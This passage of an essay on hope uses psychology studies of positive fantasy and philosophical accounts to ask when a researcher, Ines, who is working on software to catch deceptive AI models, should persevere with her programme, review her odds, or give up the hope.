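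Martin mainly criticises self-help writing, particularly by Wallace Wattles, who told readers to see the things they wanted "as if they were actually around you all the time". She thinks fantasies like this, which people don't check against reality, can weaken motivation or produce "a degree of motivation unresponsive to the odds".

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied whether happy daydreams about the future sap motivation. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguish expecting success (judging it likely) from fantasising about it (enjoying images of it). They asked 83 male students in Munich, all close to graduating, how likely they were to find a suitable job and how often they had happy or unhappy daydreams about starting work. Two years later the researchers reached 40 of the students. Those who had expected success had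 received more job offers and earned more. Those with happier daydreams had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications.

The daydreams may not have caused this, since a student with rich parents might both daydream happily and feel no need to apply for anything. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, dealt with this problem by telling people what to imagine.

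| Participants | What they imagined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 164 women | Looking wonderful in high heels, or doubting that they would | Systolic blood pressure, a measure of energy, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second |
| 50 students | Winning a $200 essay prize with everything going well, or things going badly | Self-rated energy averaged 2.2 out of 5 after the happy version and 2.8 after the unhappy one |
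| 40 students | A perfect week ahead, or simply the week ahead | Energy averaged 2.3 against 3.0, and a week later they rated how the week had gone at 5.7 against 6.6 out of 7 |
| 80 students, half of them thirsty | Having a drink, or doing well academically | Energy fell more when the fantasy concerned whatever they needed most at the time |

The effects are modest, and the most striking one, in the third row, is the least convincing. The weekly rating was partly based on a question about how the week compared with what the student had imagined, so students whom the researchers had told to imagine a perfect week were bound to find an ordinary one disappointing.

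Later studies of mental contrasting, a related technique in which someone pictures success and then the obstacles to it, have had mixed results. According to *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, the technique makes people try harder when they expect to succeed and let go when they don't. Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski (2025), in *On the Dangers of Overthinking*, looked at what 61 Polish students wrote about an exam about three weeks away. The 29 who wrote only about doing well got much the same grades as the 32 who went on to mention obstacles. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed 2026 replication of a 2012 experiment. In the replication, mental contrasting made no significant difference among people with low expectations.

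Neither study repeats the 2011 experiments, so they don't refute the claim that happy fantasies use up energy. But most of the evidence for that claim comes from Oettingen and her collaborators, and much of it concerns students over short periods. This evidence is little more than a reason for Ines to be careful about her evenings of imagining a safe future.

Milona replies to Martin that hope is not at fault in these cases. Wattles went wrong because he falsely believed that picturing things attracts them. Given that belief, his fantasies were an attempt to get what he wanted. Milona also holds that the student's belief about her chances shapes any desire that amounts to hope. If she hopes to attend a decent college and thinks the Ivy League is out of reach, her hope should lead her to picture the state university. If she pictures Harvard anyway, she is playing, like a *Star Trek* fan who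 daydreams about diplomacy between galaxies.

This doesn't seem to cover the Munich graduates. They were daydreaming about ordinary jobs that they wanted and could get, so their fantasies were neither playful nor based on an obvious mistake. Kappes and Oettingen also say that an idealised fantasy can be realistic. Whether to blame the hope or the daydream for the unsent applications is mostly a question about how to use the word "hope".

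Oettingen's work does improve on Martin's warning in one respect. Martin worries mainly about fantasies of the outcome, but Oettingen and Mayer expect fantasies about the route to do the same harm if everything in them goes smoothly. Picturing a meeting at which a company's lawyers agree to everything in ten minutes is no better for Ines than picturing the celebration afterwards. So she should notice whether anything ever goes wrong in what she imagines. A more reliable sign is her record of work, such as how many experiments she ran and how many companies she called last month. If those numbers fall while she feels as hopeful as ever, the fantasy is probably replacing the work.

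### When the permission spreads

When Ines joined, she judged that a 5% chance of success permitted her to spend two years on the programme before reviewing her decision, with the hospital job to go back to and her savings untouched. Eighteen months later money is short, and the director asks whether staff would defer a quarter of their pay. She agrees, because she has already decided that the work is worth it. In the spring she lends the programme most of her savings for the same reason.

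She never judged that 5% permitted this. The chance was good enough for what she was giving up at the time, and she is now giving up more. On the square-root rule, the programme was worth 22.4 and the hospital job 15, but that assumed a score of 0 for failure. If the loan and the missing pay reduce that score to −10, the programme is worth

−10 + √0.05 × (100 + 10) ≈ 14.6

which is less than the hospital job. Her credence hasn't changed, and neither has her boldness.

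She can recognise this mistake by how she defends the new commitment. If her sister asks why she lent the money and she answers by explaining why she joined, she hasn't considered the loan itself. She may also bring up the survival of humanity, although the loan will only fund one team for four more months. A permission should therefore name the commitment it covers.

### When no news counts against the hope

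Milona thinks the real danger of hope is wishful thinking, in which wanting something makes a person believe that it is true or likely. In his account, the desire and the belief are so closely connected that the desire may make the person overestimate the chances, though he says he knows of no data either way. If Ines has written down her old estimate, she can easily see whether it has risen. But wishful thinking can also keep her estimate at 5% through two years of bad news, which is harder to notice.

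The extreme case is Marcel's example of a mother who hopes for the return of a son who is almost certainly dead. Marcel had met people like her. According to *Gabriel Marcel Philosopher of Mystery*, he traced missing soldiers for the French Red Cross in the First World War and often met bereaved families in person.

Suppose a comrade tells the mother that he saw her son fall. She answers that he could have been mistaken in the smoke. The army lists her son as dead, and she answers that armies make clerical errors. When the prisoners come home without him, she says that some must still be in distant hospitals. Each answer is possible, and a careful person might give any one of them. Her hope has gone wrong because she would have an answer to any evidence that he is dead.

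For Martin, the mother's fault is theoretical if she is deceiving herself about the odds and probably practical if she isn't. Even if she is honest with herself about the odds, she can be wrong to go on setting a place for her son at the table if this keeps her from her other children.

Ines can make the same mistake as the mother, with more plausible excuses. She can tell herself that a company stopped calling because it is reorganising, or that a test failed because its design was flawed. To check herself, she can ask what result in the next year would make her think the programme was less likely to succeed. If she can't think of one, or can think only of results that could never happen, evidence no longer affects her hope.

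### Hopes that experience cannot disappoint

Martin does allow that one sort of hope may rightly be immune to evidence. Her example is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow, a Native American people whom the United States forced onto a reservation. They could no longer hunt or fight other tribes, the activities that had defined a good Crow life. Plenty Coups hoped his people would find a new way to live well, although he couldn't imagine what it would be.

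Stonestreet explains why Martin thinks such a hope escapes disappointment. An ordinary hope weakens when the future someone pictures starts to look less likely, but Plenty Coups had no picture of the new life. Nothing that happened could decisively show that it wasn't coming, so evidence would never force him to give up the hope. Following Kant's defence of faith in God, Martin concludes that practical reasons may then justify someone in relying on the outcome.

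The claim that nothing could count against the hope seems slightly too strong, because the death of every Crow would have ended it. Short of that, the argument is plausible.

Ines hopes that AI companies will use her software to catch deceptive models, and she can say what success would look like and roughly when it would have to happen. Her hope can be disappointed, because the software could fail its tests or companies could refuse to use it. If she finds that nothing could disappoint her, she has either stopped looking at the evidence or changed what she hopes for, perhaps to "our ideas will make a difference somehow".

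Her hope for humanity is a little closer to Plenty Coups's, since humanity might get through in a way that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason not to put humanity's chance at zero just because every known plan looks bad. But the outcome is still definite enough that it could fail to happen, and news about AI can make it less likely. She also can't plan around an unknown way through, so the possibility doesn't help her choose between working on the software and taking the job with the regulator.

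### Writing the review before the evidence arrives

Ines can best protect herself against all of these failures by deciding in advance how she will interpret the evidence. Martin doesn't give a procedure for this, but her account suggests one, in which a hoper says what would change her estimate of the chance of success and how far she may act on the hope at each level of that estimate.

Ines chooses as her milestone that, by the end of the second year, the software must detect planted lies in a model the team has never worked with, at an error rate the team sets now. She thinks a programme that will eventually succeed has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone, and one that will eventually fail has a 30% chance, because companies can refuse to use software that passes the test.

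Now imagine 1,000 programmes like hers. At a 5% chance, 50 will succeed and 950 will fail.

| | Will succeed | Will fail | Total | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the milestone | 40 | 285 | 325 | 40 ÷ 325 ≈ 12.3% |
| Miss the milestone | 10 | 665 | 675 | 10 ÷ 675 ≈ 1.5% |

Her credence should fall from 5% to about 1.5% if the team misses the milestone, and rise to about 12% if it succeeds. She should expect a miss, since 675 of the 1,000 programmes fail to reach it. If she has told herself from the start that the milestone is a formality, she didn't really believe the 5%.

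She has to write down the 80% and the 30% along with the milestone, because after a miss she will be tempted to say that even good programmes often stumble at this stage. If she then lowers the 80% to 50%, her credence after the miss will be 3.6% instead of 1.5%, more than double, only because she changed her mind about the test. Someone outside the team could keep a copy of what she wrote.

Reaching a harder milestone would give her stronger evidence that the programme will succeed. Suppose the milestone is a major AI company signing a contract to use the software, and a programme that will eventually fail has only a 5% chance of reaching it. If a programme that will succeed still has an 80% chance, reaching the milestone would raise her credence to about 46%, while missing it would lower her credence to about 1.1%.

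She can also list outside events that would lower the estimate, such as all the companies adopting a rival tool, or strong evidence that superintelligent AI will arrive before the software is ready. Smaller setbacks between reviews, like one failed experiment, needn't change it, for the reasons that make perseverance rational.

Then she writes down the most that each level permits:

| Credence at the review | The most it permits |
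|---|---|
| Above 10% | Committing for three more years and moving closer to the team |
| 3–10% | Staying until the next review, with the hospital job still open and no loans |
| 1–3% | Staying six months while she compares the programme with her other aims again |
| Below 1% | Helping to publish what the team has learned, then leaving |

These levels are hers, and Martin's account doesn't supply them. A colleague with other aims would draw the lines elsewhere.

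### What the new number leaves open

Suppose the team misses the milestone, so Ines's chance of success is now about 1.5%. Eight of the original ten years remain, and if each is still worth as much at the hospital, they score 12. Under the square-root rule, the programme now scores √0.0148 × 100, or about 12.2, which is practically the same.

So Ines's new credence doesn't settle whether she should stop. On Martin's account, what a chance permits depends on the hoper's scheme of ends, and hers may have changed in two years. If her father has had a stroke, and regular hours near his home raise the hospital's score to 16, she should leave. A colleague with the same 1.5% credence might have nobody to look after and enjoy the work so much that she scores failure at 5. The programme is then worth 5 + 0.1217 × 95, or about 16.6, to her, so she can reasonably stay.

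If the team misses the milestone, the programme's plain expected value is 1.5, far less than the hospital's 12, so someone who goes by plain expected value would clearly leave. But that person wouldn't have joined on the original scores. If the team reaches the milestone, the programme's plain expected value is 12.3, slightly more than the hospital's, and Ines no longer needs to be bold to stay.

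She can also lose the permission because of her ends, even if the odds haven't moved. If her father had his stroke in the first year, while her credence was still 5%, she could rightly decide that 5% was no longer enough.

### Reasons to let go

Blöser and Stahl agree that a person may give up a hope because she revises its probability or because she stops seeing that probability as good enough. They think that giving up a fundamental hope, one that is part of who she is, can also mean losing part of herself. Their example is a young activist who thinks a low chance of sweeping political change justifies working hard for it. Later in life she thinks she is justified only in working for smaller, likelier improvements. If she valued herself as someone who fought for sweeping change, she has lost that part of herself, and whether the shift is reasonable depends on whether she had reason to preserve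 it.

Blöser and Stahl add reasons for giving up a hope that have nothing to do with its odds. A mother may stop imagining brilliant careers for her children because she no longer thinks a loving parent has to. Someone may also come to doubt the identity that the hope is part of. They take from Charles Taylor the case of a woman from a racial minority who feels uneasy in company and at first puts it down to shame at not fitting in. She gradually realises she has been noticing subtle discrimination. Her old hope of fitting in now looks submissive, and she might replace it with a hope of making the community more accepting.

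The identity may also stop being available. Nobody today can live as a nineteenth-century nobleman, so a person who still hopes for a nobleman's successes is committed to the false belief that they are possible. Similarly, if AI systems came to do all safety research better than people, Ines might no longer be able to live as a safety researcher, even though humanity's prospects had improved. She would then have good reason to give up the hopes that belong to that life.

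Blöser and Stahl distinguish all of these reasons from mere causes, such as brainwashing, which can destroy a hope without showing that anything was wrong with it. Exhaustion is a more common cause. If Ines loses hope in a week of bad sleep and frightening headlines, she may need rest, but she hasn't learned anything about the programme. She should wait for the review before deciding whether to resign.

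She would keep most of her identity if she moved to the regulator, much as MIRI kept its aim when it put policy ahead of research. She would lose more of it if she went back to the hospital. After a year there, a report of a deceptive AI model might be only a piece of news to her, when it used to be a reason to design a new test. On Blöser and Stahl's account, someone loses such an identity when considerations that once gave her reasons to act no longer do.

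The loss is real, and she should count it. When the programme scores 12.2 and the hospital 12, the loss could properly decide the matter in favour of staying. But it can't raise the 1.5%, and it gives the programme's donors no reason to keep paying. It also makes her a poor judge of the milestone, which is the best argument for having set the terms two years earlier.

Even when Ines has good reason to give up the hope, she may not be able to do it at once. Han-Pile points out in *Hope and Agency* that nobody can simply decide to be hopeful, and the same is true of becoming less hopeful. Milona suggests treating an unwanted hope like an unwanted fear. Someone afraid of a spider she knows is harmless can concentrate on the fact that it can't bite through human skin. If Ines catches herself planning the launch party, she can reread the report on the missed milestone. She can hand in her notice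 before the feeling has gone.
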